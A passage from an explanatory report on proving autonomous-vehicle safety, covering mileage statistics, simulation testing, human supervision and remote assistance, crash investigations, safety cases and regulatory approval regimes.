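where α sets the initial rate of fatal failures, s is the number of deaths in each, and β is the speed of improvement. Perrone, who runs a company that sells vehicle automation, assumes α = 0.01 and s = 2. To reach one death per 100 million miles then takes four trillion miles if β is 0.5, and about 10²¹ if β is 0.3. These inputs are assumptions, and experience contradicts them. Even with the faster improvement, and counting only miles on the road, the formula implies that Waymo's cars would have killed several hundred people by now.

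### Counting more common events

Deaths are too rare to count quickly, so a company can count injuries, crashes or near misses instead. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so measuring the injury rate takes about one-seventieth as many miles.

To estimate a death rate from an injury rate, the company has to assume that its cars have about the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers, which may not be true. A fleet could have an excellent injury record because it avoids nearly all the low-speed collisions that cause whiplash, yet still have a rare fault that sends a car into a road crew at 65 mph. The injury record would not show that fault until the first such crash.

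Comparisons that include minor crashes also depend on what counts as a crash. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* covers tests between 2014 and 2017, when automated cars had one crash per 42,017 miles and ordinary cars had about one per 500,000. The automated cars' rate was about 12 times higher, but testers had to report minor collisions that ordinary drivers often don't. In the most common type of crash, another driver hit the automated car from behind, and 60% of crashes happened at relative speeds below 10 mph. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that Americans fail to report 60% of crashes, and allowing for those raises the human rate from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles.

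Near misses, such as emergency braking, are even more common, but they mainly reveal dangers the system has already recognised. A car that detects a pedestrian late will brake hard and record a near miss. But if it never detects the pedestrian and happens to miss them by a metre, it records nothing unless somebody reviews the sensor data with better software.

### Bayesian methods

The rule of three assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In practice, engineers have already analysed its hazards, tested it on tracks and perhaps verified some of its parts. Bayesian methods start with a probability based on that work and update it as the miles accumulate.

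For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car would cause 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, half the human average, but see a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw. The table shows how that 10% changes for two possible flaws, one that makes the car 50 times as deadly as human drivers and one that makes it twice as deadly.

| Miles without a death | Remaining chance of the severe flaw | Remaining chance of the moderate flaw |
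|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 million | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 10 million | 0.03% | 8.5% |
| 100 million | Practically zero | 1.8% |

Ten million miles without incident almost rule out a disastrous flaw but barely change the probability of a moderate one. This is a good argument for starting with a small fleet, because early miles quickly rule out the worst flaws while few people are exposed to them.

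The calculation requires an honest estimate of confidence before testing. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a Bayesian version of Kalra and Paddock's question. Its author considers this version more realistic, since nobody would build a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. But strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after a test without failures depends heavily on confidence before it, so a company that starts at 99.9% will sound certain after very little driving.

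### Testing chosen situations

Most test miles are uneventful, so engineers also test particular situations directly. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) defines scenario-based testing as evaluating a system in representative and safety-critical traffic situations rather than by total mileage alone.

The saving can be enormous. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 100,000 miles. If the car passes 3,000 tests of this situation, the rule of three puts its failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The situation then contributes at most

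(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 ÷ 100,000,000

or one failure per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to meet the situation 3,000 times.

This works only if engineers know how often the situation occurs and the tests vary as real life does. If a foam dummy always runs out at the same speed in daylight, the 3,000 tests are nearly identical. To get a figure for the whole service, engineers must add up the risk from every dangerous situation, so any situation missing from their list counts as zero risk. Two years ago, a list might well have included stopped school buses but omitted the case where a waiting car's software classifies the car as blocking the bus.

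### Simulating the dangerous moments

Butler and Finelli examined how much time faster testing could save. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a program that receives ten inputs a second can't be tested faster than it normally runs, and their ultrareliable example would still need over a million years of testing. A program that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years, because the tester can skip the time between inputs. Cars receive inputs constantly, but most involve no danger, so in principle a simulator can skip them.

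The underlying technique is importance sampling. Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of the car once in a million simulated seconds. The simulator can make this happen once in 100 seconds instead, and count each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. On average, the weighted crash count is the same as with ordinary traffic, but the tester sees far more crashes and so gets a usable estimate much sooner.

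Real crashes are harder to produce than this, because they often need several road users to make particular moves in sequence. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain that ordinary importance sampling becomes very inefficient in such cases, so many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects. Rarity also makes machine learning harder. If one moment in a million is dangerous, the others contribute nothing to the training signal on average, and the size of the signal is unrelated to the danger, then the signal from all the data has at least a million times the variance of the signal from the dangerous moments alone. This noise hides the useful examples, and it grows as the car gets safer and dangerous moments become rarer.

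Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, therefore trained simulated drivers only on dangerous moments. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles, the method removes the long stretches when everyone behaves as expected and keeps events such as a driver running a red light. The simulated drivers learn when a risky manoeuvre would test the car most. The researchers then ran a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, where its hardware had to respond to simulated traffic. They reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain applied to measuring deaths, the 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000.

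Feng and colleagues say that the method introduces no bias, meaning that its estimate matches what ordinary driving in the same simulated traffic would eventually give. Whether it matches a real city depends on the traffic model. CCAT, the research centre that helped to fund the work, reports in *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) that the data behind Mcity's simulations come from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. If drivers in Miami run red lights three times as often, the simulator will underestimate that risk threefold, however many runs it makes. It also can't include behaviour that neither the data nor the programmers supplied.

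More computing power doesn't solve this. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, leaving doubts about the test equipment as the main limit. If there is a 5% chance that the failure that matters won't show up in the simulator, a billion simulated miles can't justify more than about 95% confidence. A company can reduce the doubt by checking the simulator's predictions against real events common enough to count, such as hard braking, but these checks have the least data on dangerous moments.

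### What a software update does to the evidence

All of this evidence is about the software version that drove the miles. A new version could be safer, but a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to be highly confident that this hasn't happened is to run the new version for a long time without seeing a failure from the change.

Driverless fleets rarely keep one software release in use for 275 million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week covers only 16 million miles with a release that stays in use for eight weeks. If nobody dies in that time, the rule of three shows only that the release's death rate is below 19 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human average. The fleet would have to keep the same release for more than two and a half years to reach 275 million miles.

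Nobody thinks that every update makes the old evidence worthless, since most of the software usually stays the same. The company has to put a figure on how likely the update is to be harmless. If it is 99% sure of each update, and the doubts are independent, its confidence that 20 updates in a row were all harmless is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82%. A good history of updates justifies less than one might expect. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods, n successes in n attempts, with no other knowledge, give a chance of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next one succeeds. After ten good updates, that is 92%.

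Companies can test new software by replaying recorded drives with it and by releasing it to a few cars first. In a fleet that drives two million miles a week, a trial on 5% of the cars covers 100,000 miles in a week. That gives it a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 33,000 miles, but little chance of revealing much rarer ones. Waymo linked 12 school-bus citations to its August 2025 release over about seven weeks, or one per 1.2 million miles if the fleet drove two million miles a week. A one-week trial would have had only about an 8% chance of producing even one citation. Replaying recorded school-bus stops could have done much better, if the team had thought to check for cars that set off early.

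### A newcomer with one million clean miles

A company has driven one million miles on public roads with nobody behind the wheel and no crash of any kind. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's rates to show how likely a fleet no better than human drivers would be to do the same.

| Event | Number expected from human drivers in 1 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.011 | 99% |
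| Reported injuries | 0.77 | 46% |
| Reported crashes | 1.9 | 15% |
| All crashes, including unreported ones | 3.8 | 2% |

The record is decent evidence that the cars crash less often than people do, if the company reported every minor collision. It shows little about injuries and almost nothing about deaths. Even a fleet 100 times as deadly as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of driving a million miles without killing anyone.

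Google was in a similar position in 2015, with 11 crashes, two involving injuries, in 1.3 million miles. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That is right for deaths and for modest improvements, but 10 million miles could probably be enough to show an improvement if a fleet had a tenth of the human injury rate.

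The million miles would be even weaker evidence if they came from a test track, a few chosen routes or cars with safety drivers. Understanding Robots makes this point about Tesla, whose taxis in California still have safety drivers, and Zoox, which takes most riders in San Francisco only to about a dozen selected destinations. In Texas, Tesla has registered at least 158 taxis without a steering wheel. If each drove around 670 miles a week, as a Waymo car did in late 2025, they would need about nine months to reach the 3.9 million injury-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's table and about 50 years to reach 275 million.

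The newcomer can't wait 50 years, so mileage can't be its main argument for launching. It has to rely on hazard analysis, scenario tests and simulation, and start with few enough cars, at low enough speeds, to limit the damage if the analysis or testing is wrong. A sensible first goal for its road driving is to rule out severe flaws, which takes about ten million miles.

### A fleet with 270 million miles

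Over the distance Waymo has driven, human drivers would have had about 208 reported injuries and about three deaths. If the fleet had 100 injuries, its injury rate would be 37 per 100 million miles, give or take 20%, which is clearly below the human rate of 77. Understanding Robots says that this much driving should be enough for rigorous comparisons with human drivers, which is true for injuries and crashes.

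For deaths it is barely enough. The table gives the highest death rate that 270 million miles would leave plausible at 95% confidence.

| Deaths in 270 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

With no deaths, the fleet's record is just enough to show that it is no worse than the average driver. One death would make that record insufficient, even if another driver caused the death by hitting a stopped taxi, so the way deaths are counted matters a great deal. The national rate counts each death once, but many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles. A company that counts every death in every crash involving its cars therefore needs a higher human benchmark for a fair comparison.

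The 270 million miles also come from many software versions, so they reflect average performance over several years better than the performance of the latest release. Even the injury count is weak evidence about a single update. If one release has six injuries in 16 million miles and the next has 12 over the same distance, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The total is the weakest evidence about parts of the operating domain that the fleet has hardly used. If 5% of the miles were on freeways and nobody died there, the upper limit for freeways alone would be 22 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's drives into closed lanes, which happened often enough to count and investigate, are much better evidence about its freeway driving than the absence of deaths would be.

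## Using people as supervisors and remote helpers

A company that can't yet prove how rarely its cars fail can still put them on the road if a person stays in charge. The person's job is to catch whatever the software misses, so the cars can accumulate miles or go on sale while engineers keep improving them. Test fleets work this way, as do Level 2 systems in private cars, whose drivers must keep watching the road.

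In 2013, Google tested a freeway driving system that relied on people to supervise it. It lent cars to employees, told them to watch the road, and filmed some of them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones while the cars travelled at up to 56 mph. The company dropped the idea and set out to build cars that needed no driver, but did not offer the public rides in them until 2020.

### Bainbridge's argument

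The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained the problem thirty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper was mainly about industrial plants, where operators had gone from running a process by hand to watching a computer run it.

She argues that designers automate a job because people are slow and make mistakes, but they can automate only the parts they understand. The operator is left with the rest, usually watching for problems and taking over when they occur.

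Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An operator who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make the process swing, then struggle to tell whether a fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

The operator also needs to know the current state of the system. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act at once has no time for that.

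Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer was chosen because it makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can, a person can't check those decisions in real time.

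The better the automation, then, the less practice and attention its supervisor has when it fails. Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a prototype makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and a busy, well-practised supervisor misses one mistake in 1,000. One mistake gets through every

100 × 1,000 = 100,000 miles

Engineers then make the software 100 times better, so that it makes a mistake every 10,000 miles. A supervisor who covers 100 miles a day now sees one every 100 working days and, having stopped expecting them, misses one in ten:

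10,000 × 10 = 100,000 miles

The public is no safer than before. Real supervisors may not get worse this quickly, and Bainbridge gives no such rates. But a company that measures only its software would miss the effect.

Her advice depends on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Failures that develop within seconds also need an automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. A person can help when the process can wait for several minutes, but a car traveling at 65 mph can't wait that long.

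### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator with hands off the wheel while the simulated car drives itself. An alert sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. Only five experiments used a real car.

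The average across all conditions was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph covers 79 metres. Comparisons within the same experiment show what changes it:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
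| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert by sound or vibration, against a visual alert only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and type of alert each come from five or fewer experiments.

Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to resume control when they had more time available, so a slow takeover may mean the driver saw no need to hurry. The slowest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

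For safety, the slowest drivers matter more than the average. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individuals could take much longer than the average takeover times, and that the analysis measured how quickly people took over but not how well. If takeover times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and followed a log-normal curve with the long upper tail common in reaction times, one driver in 100 would need more than 8 seconds.

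Real drivers probably take over more slowly than volunteers in the experiments. A volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen within the hour, and one who has already taken over once is a second faster the next time. An owner whose car has driven well for months has neither advantage.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel while the software drove at 45 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

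| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the woman, but never classifies her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, where an attentive driver would have had her in view |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds back the brakes for a second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
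| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Uber had designed the one-second pause in braking to prevent needless hard stops and to give the operator time to take control. When the pause ended, the software still didn't brake hard, because its designers allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent a crash, and it was too late to prevent this one.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. This operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down for nearly a third of it. Investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors.

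Uber was also responsible for this. The employee had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance. The company relied on her attention to make up for known weaknesses in its software but hardly ever checked that she was paying attention. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the cameras inside its cars, and about five months earlier Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one.

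An automatic safeguard would probably have worked better. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking system on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been somewhat worse.

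### Supervised driving in private cars

Uber could choose, train and film the operators who supervised its self-driving cars, whereas a carmaker that sells a Level 2 system leaves that supervision to its customers.

Tesla's Autopilot has the longest federal record. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in December 2023, after discussions with regulators, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot because its controls might not keep drivers engaged. In 211 of the 467 crashes in the agency's breakdown, reported in IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's "weak driver engagement system" didn't suit how freely drivers could use it. The agency identified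 at least 13 fatal crashes, and in 2024 it opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

These counts show that drivers often fail at the job the system leaves them. Without mileage figures, though, we can't tell from the counts whether supervised cars crash more often than ordinary ones, whose drivers also run into stopped vehicles.

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles city streets and has drawn several investigations. One, into traffic violations, covers 58 incidents, according to Electrek. Another concerns how the system performs when glare, dust or fog blinds its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Even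 in a simulator, the average volunteer needs nearly three seconds to take over after an alert. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded this investigation, which now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA 2026, opening notice). Nine crashes are few for a fleet of that size, but the agency believes gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others.

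Two cases from later in 2026 are harder to interpret. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that federal investigators confirmed the override in July. In October, a Tesla drove through a marked freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with the system on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

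### Do monitoring and clear limits help?

Carmakers reply that a driver who stops paying attention can regain focus. A camera can track the driver's eyes and trigger an alarm when the driver looks away from the road, and the system can be restricted to the places it was designed for.

The takeover experiments support part of this. Alerts that drivers can hear or feel, empty hands and predictable handovers each shorten takeover time by 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A system limited to a narrow domain, such as slow freeway traffic, can often predict when it will need the driver. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. With the distribution used above, about three drivers in 1,000 would take longer than that.

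Evidence from Level 2 systems on the road is less encouraging. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and monitors whether they are watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two 2024 crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Three people died, and neither driver tried to brake. According to CBT News, the board believes that Ford's monitoring doesn't deal effectively with distraction and that both crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise.

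The NTSB found that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, so the crash is weak evidence of how automation affects sober drivers. It is still a fair test of the monitoring, which is meant for drivers who aren't fit to supervise. The NTSB has recommended better detection of distraction and federal performance standards, so it evidently thinks monitoring can improve. That seems right, but even when a camera detects that the driver's eyes are open and facing forwards, it can't detect whether the driver has noticed the stopped car ahead.

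Companies that employ test drivers can do more to keep them attentive than carmakers can with their customers. They can put two people in each test car, limit shifts and review the video. This makes supervision a reasonable way to test a prototype, but paying two people per car is too expensive for a taxi business.

### What remote helpers do

Driverless taxi companies have moved the person out of the car. In remote assistance, a car slows or stops when its software can't choose an action with confidence, and sends a request to an office. An agent there looks at the car's camera images and answers a question, confirms that the car may go, or suggests a path. The software still steers, brakes and avoids obstacles. Other staff talk to passengers or retrieve cars that can't move.

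Remote driving, in which a person in an office steers and brakes the car, is more sensitive to delay than giving the car advice. If transmitting video and commands takes 0.3 seconds in total, a car at 25 mph travels 3.4 metres in that time, plus the distance it covers while the person reacts. An agent who only gives advice can take several seconds to assess the scene, provided the car can wait safely.

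Remote assistance avoids much of what worried Bainbridge. Agents don't have to watch for rare failures, because the car calls them, and with a large fleet they get constant practice. But they start each request knowing almost nothing about what led up to it, which may be one reason a Waymo agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

Remote agents also can't help with mistakes the car doesn't detect. If the software misidentifies a closed lane as open, that error won't trigger a request for help.

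### How many helpers a fleet needs

Suppose 4,000 vehicles each need two minutes of help every five hours. That makes 800 requests an hour, and the average number of busy helpers is

800 × (2 ÷ 60) ≈ 27

Twenty-seven helpers would not be enough, because requests arrive at random and a queue builds up whenever several come together. Standard queueing formulas, which assume that requests are independent and vary in length, give these waits:

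| Helpers on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 93% | 5.5 minutes |
| 30 | 43% | 15 seconds |
| 35 | 8% | 1 second |

With 35 on duty, each helper serves about 114 vehicles. Covering every hour of the week takes roughly five employees per post, or about 175 people, which is still a small cost compared with 4,000 drivers. But these numbers depend heavily on how often the cars need help. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the driverless taxi company Cruise, which General Motors has since closed, said its cars had remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. At that rate, 4,000 vehicles would keep 80 to 160 helpers busy.

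The formulas fail when one event affects many cars. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and 800 of the vehicles request help at once, each needing two minutes of a helper's time, 35 helpers can answer 17.5 requests a minute, and the last car waits about 46 minutes. Answering everyone within four minutes would take 400 helpers, nearly all of whom would be idle on a normal day. A car that gets its answer may also need help again at the next junction if the lights are out there too.

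### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote human agent before crossing. That evening, many of the cars stood at junctions waiting for a response.

In its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the gridlock primarily on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. It said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests had slowed the replies (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). It also admitted that the backlog had added to congestion on "already-overwhelmed streets" (Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during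 S.F. power outages*).

Six weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission more detail. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests began to climb well above normal. Waymo doesn't explain the timing, although the sun had just set and evening traffic was building. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

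Over those 11 hours the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. The stops totaled at least 53 hours. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, which leaves at most 63 in which someone had to come and move the car, including two in which first responders moved it.

The figures support Waymo's explanation of a backlog, since most cars could drive on once they had an answer. They also make the 7,000 crossings less impressive, because a car that waited ten minutes before crossing could still count as a success. If every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been more than one long stop for every five crossings. The true ratio is lower because Waymo also counted stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, but it doesn't say how many of those there were.

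Waymo also did not disclose the number of requests or the number of agents on duty, which would show whether it had too few staff. The judge had asked how long the stoppages lasted and whether passengers were on board, but Waymo gave neither durations nor a passenger count.

Waymo's repairs aim to reduce the cars' requests for help rather than add staff. An alert now goes off when questions about dead signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. This is sensible, because one decision can replace hundreds of identical answers, but it deals specifically with blackouts. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, which could damage roads and cut the data link as well as the power. Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's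 new rules to address.

### Should such a service count as autonomous?

There is a good case for calling a car driverless even if remote staff sometimes help it. The software does all the driving, including stopping when it can't continue, and SAE's Level 4 requires no more than that. Human taxi drivers also call a dispatcher when a street is blocked, and this doesn't make the dispatcher the driver. Waymo wants a similar distinction and urged the commission to bar services that use Level 2 cars from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi", a rule that would also hamper its competitors.

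The opposite view is that a car isn't acting on its own when it waits for an agent to confirm that it may cross a junction. The agent's approval can also affect safety, as the wrong answer about the school bus showed. If a company needed one agent for every car, the agents would in effect be drivers working from an office.

Both answers are partly right. The car does all but a small part of its driving autonomously, but the service as a whole depends on people, more on some days than others. The number of vehicles per helper is a useful measure for ordinary days but would have given no warning of the blackout. A regulator could measure this dependence better by having a company stop answering requests from part of its fleet, on a closed course or late at night, and timing how long the cars block the road.

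## Deciding whether to approve release

Before a company removes the safety drivers from its cars, someone has to decide whether the hazard analysis, test results and plans for remote help show that the risk is acceptable. Measuring the death rate directly would take far more miles than a company can drive beforehand, so the decision depends on an argument that the cars are safe enough. Countries differ on who must accept that argument and when.

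### Building and attacking a safety case

A safety case breaks a large claim, such as "these cars are acceptably safe in this city", into smaller claims that evidence can support. It also includes an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the large one.

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars are safe around freeway roadworks, and allows itself six entries into closed lanes per 100 million miles. Part of its case might look like this (the details are invented):

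| Claim | Evidence | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| The cars meet a closed lane that isn't on their map at most once in 20,000 miles | Fleet records | The records run from January to March, when crews close fewer lanes |
| The software misses fewer than one such closure in 1,000 | 3,000 staged closures without a miss | Every test used clean cones in good light |
| A car that recognises a closure stays out of it | Simulated drives past closures | No simulation put another hazard in the open lane |

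The argument is that a car enters a closed lane either because it doesn't recognise the closure or because it recognises it and drives in anyway. The first two claims limit unrecognised entries to

(1 ÷ 20,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 5 per 100 million miles

which leaves one per 100 million miles for the other kind.

A reviewer now looks for reasons to reject the case. If closures are twice as common in July, unrecognised entries alone could reach ten per 100 million miles, which would make the case fail even though every test result in it is correct. The gap in the third row resembles the planning fault that sent Waymo's cars between the cones in May. The reviewer could also challenge the argument itself, because it omits the possibility that a remote agent wrongly tells a car to proceed.

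People who write safety cases don't always want to find such problems. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The review also found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades.

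The standard UL 4600 partly remedies this. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020 for autonomous products, and Koopman led the drafting. Much of it lists hazards and common mistakes, and a company must either address each one in its safety case or explain why it doesn't apply. The lists extend beyond the software to maintenance, remote staff and the tools that engineers use. The company must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim had become false. In the example, a monthly count of unmapped closures would have exposed the problem by July. Someone independent of the developers then has to assess the safety case.

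UL 4600 doesn't set a minimum mileage or a maximum death rate, so two companies can conform to it while accepting very different risks.

Software updates add to the work. At a seminar described in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), safety specialists agreed that developers must keep revising a safety case as the system and its surroundings change. They saw the lack of a standard structure as a main obstacle. Some researchers treat the safety argument as a model that a computer can re-evaluate after each release, while others treat it mainly as a way for people to communicate. Automatic checks would save a lot of work, but they can't detect a hazard that nobody put in the model, such as the remote agent.

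### Who has to approve, and when

| System | Who decides before release | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | The manufacturer | Equipment standards |
| California | Two state agencies | The company's plans and record at each stage |
| European and UN type approval | A national authority | Safety management, a safety case and tests |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally |
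| Aviation | The aviation authority | Evidence traced to each requirement |

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and NHTSA's chief counsel has acknowledged that the standards were written with human drivers in mind. They contain no driving test, so a company can put driverless software in a car with a steering wheel and pedals without federal approval of how it drives.

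The rules are harder to apply to vehicles without those controls. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles per manufacturer each year. Zoox received the exemption it requested in July 2026, whereas Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab itself (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September, and the agency opened a query the same day (NHTSA, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*). By mid-September it had demanded answers under oath, with $139 million at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*).

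One federal standard requires a foot control for the brakes. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had fitted controls for certification and then removed them, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. Tesla replied by the end of October and asked the agency to keep the whole reply confidential. NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard. Texas had 773 registered Cybercabs by 17 November, according to the Tesla enthusiasts' site Teslarati in *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

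Self-certification thus lets a company expand its fleet while the regulator is still asking whether the vehicles are legal. The dispute is also about pedals and mirrors, so Tesla could win it without providing any evidence of how well the Cybercab drives.

US regulators have been slow to set federal rules for how well autonomous vehicles must drive. In spring 2025, NHTSA's agenda mentioned objective, repeatable tests of driving competence, but the law firm Sidley noted that no proposal was imminent. In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation was still only promising the first competence standards, in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

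Congress has considered making safety cases compulsory. The BUILD America 250 Act would give the department two years to write a standard requiring makers of driverless trucks to show, through a safety case, that the trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) describe the bill in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, but only a House committee had passed it, by 62 votes to 2, and the full House never voted on it. In *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), Land Line expects lawmakers to extend the existing law and leave the matter to the Congress that meets in January 2027.

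The SELF DRIVE Act, which covers automated vehicles more broadly, would also override state laws on them, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It advanced in February and then stalled because the parties didn't agree. An earlier draft let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, Smart Cities Dive reported. Self-certification would put the safety argument on record without ensuring that anyone with a reason to challenge it had done so.

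California approves autonomous cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The state can therefore withdraw part of its permission because of how the cars behave, as it did for freeway driving in November.

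Under type approval, a national authority examines a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially only for small series. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case. Manufacturers must pass an audit of how they manage safety, show that their simulators are credible, record driving data and monitor the vehicles in service. The systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

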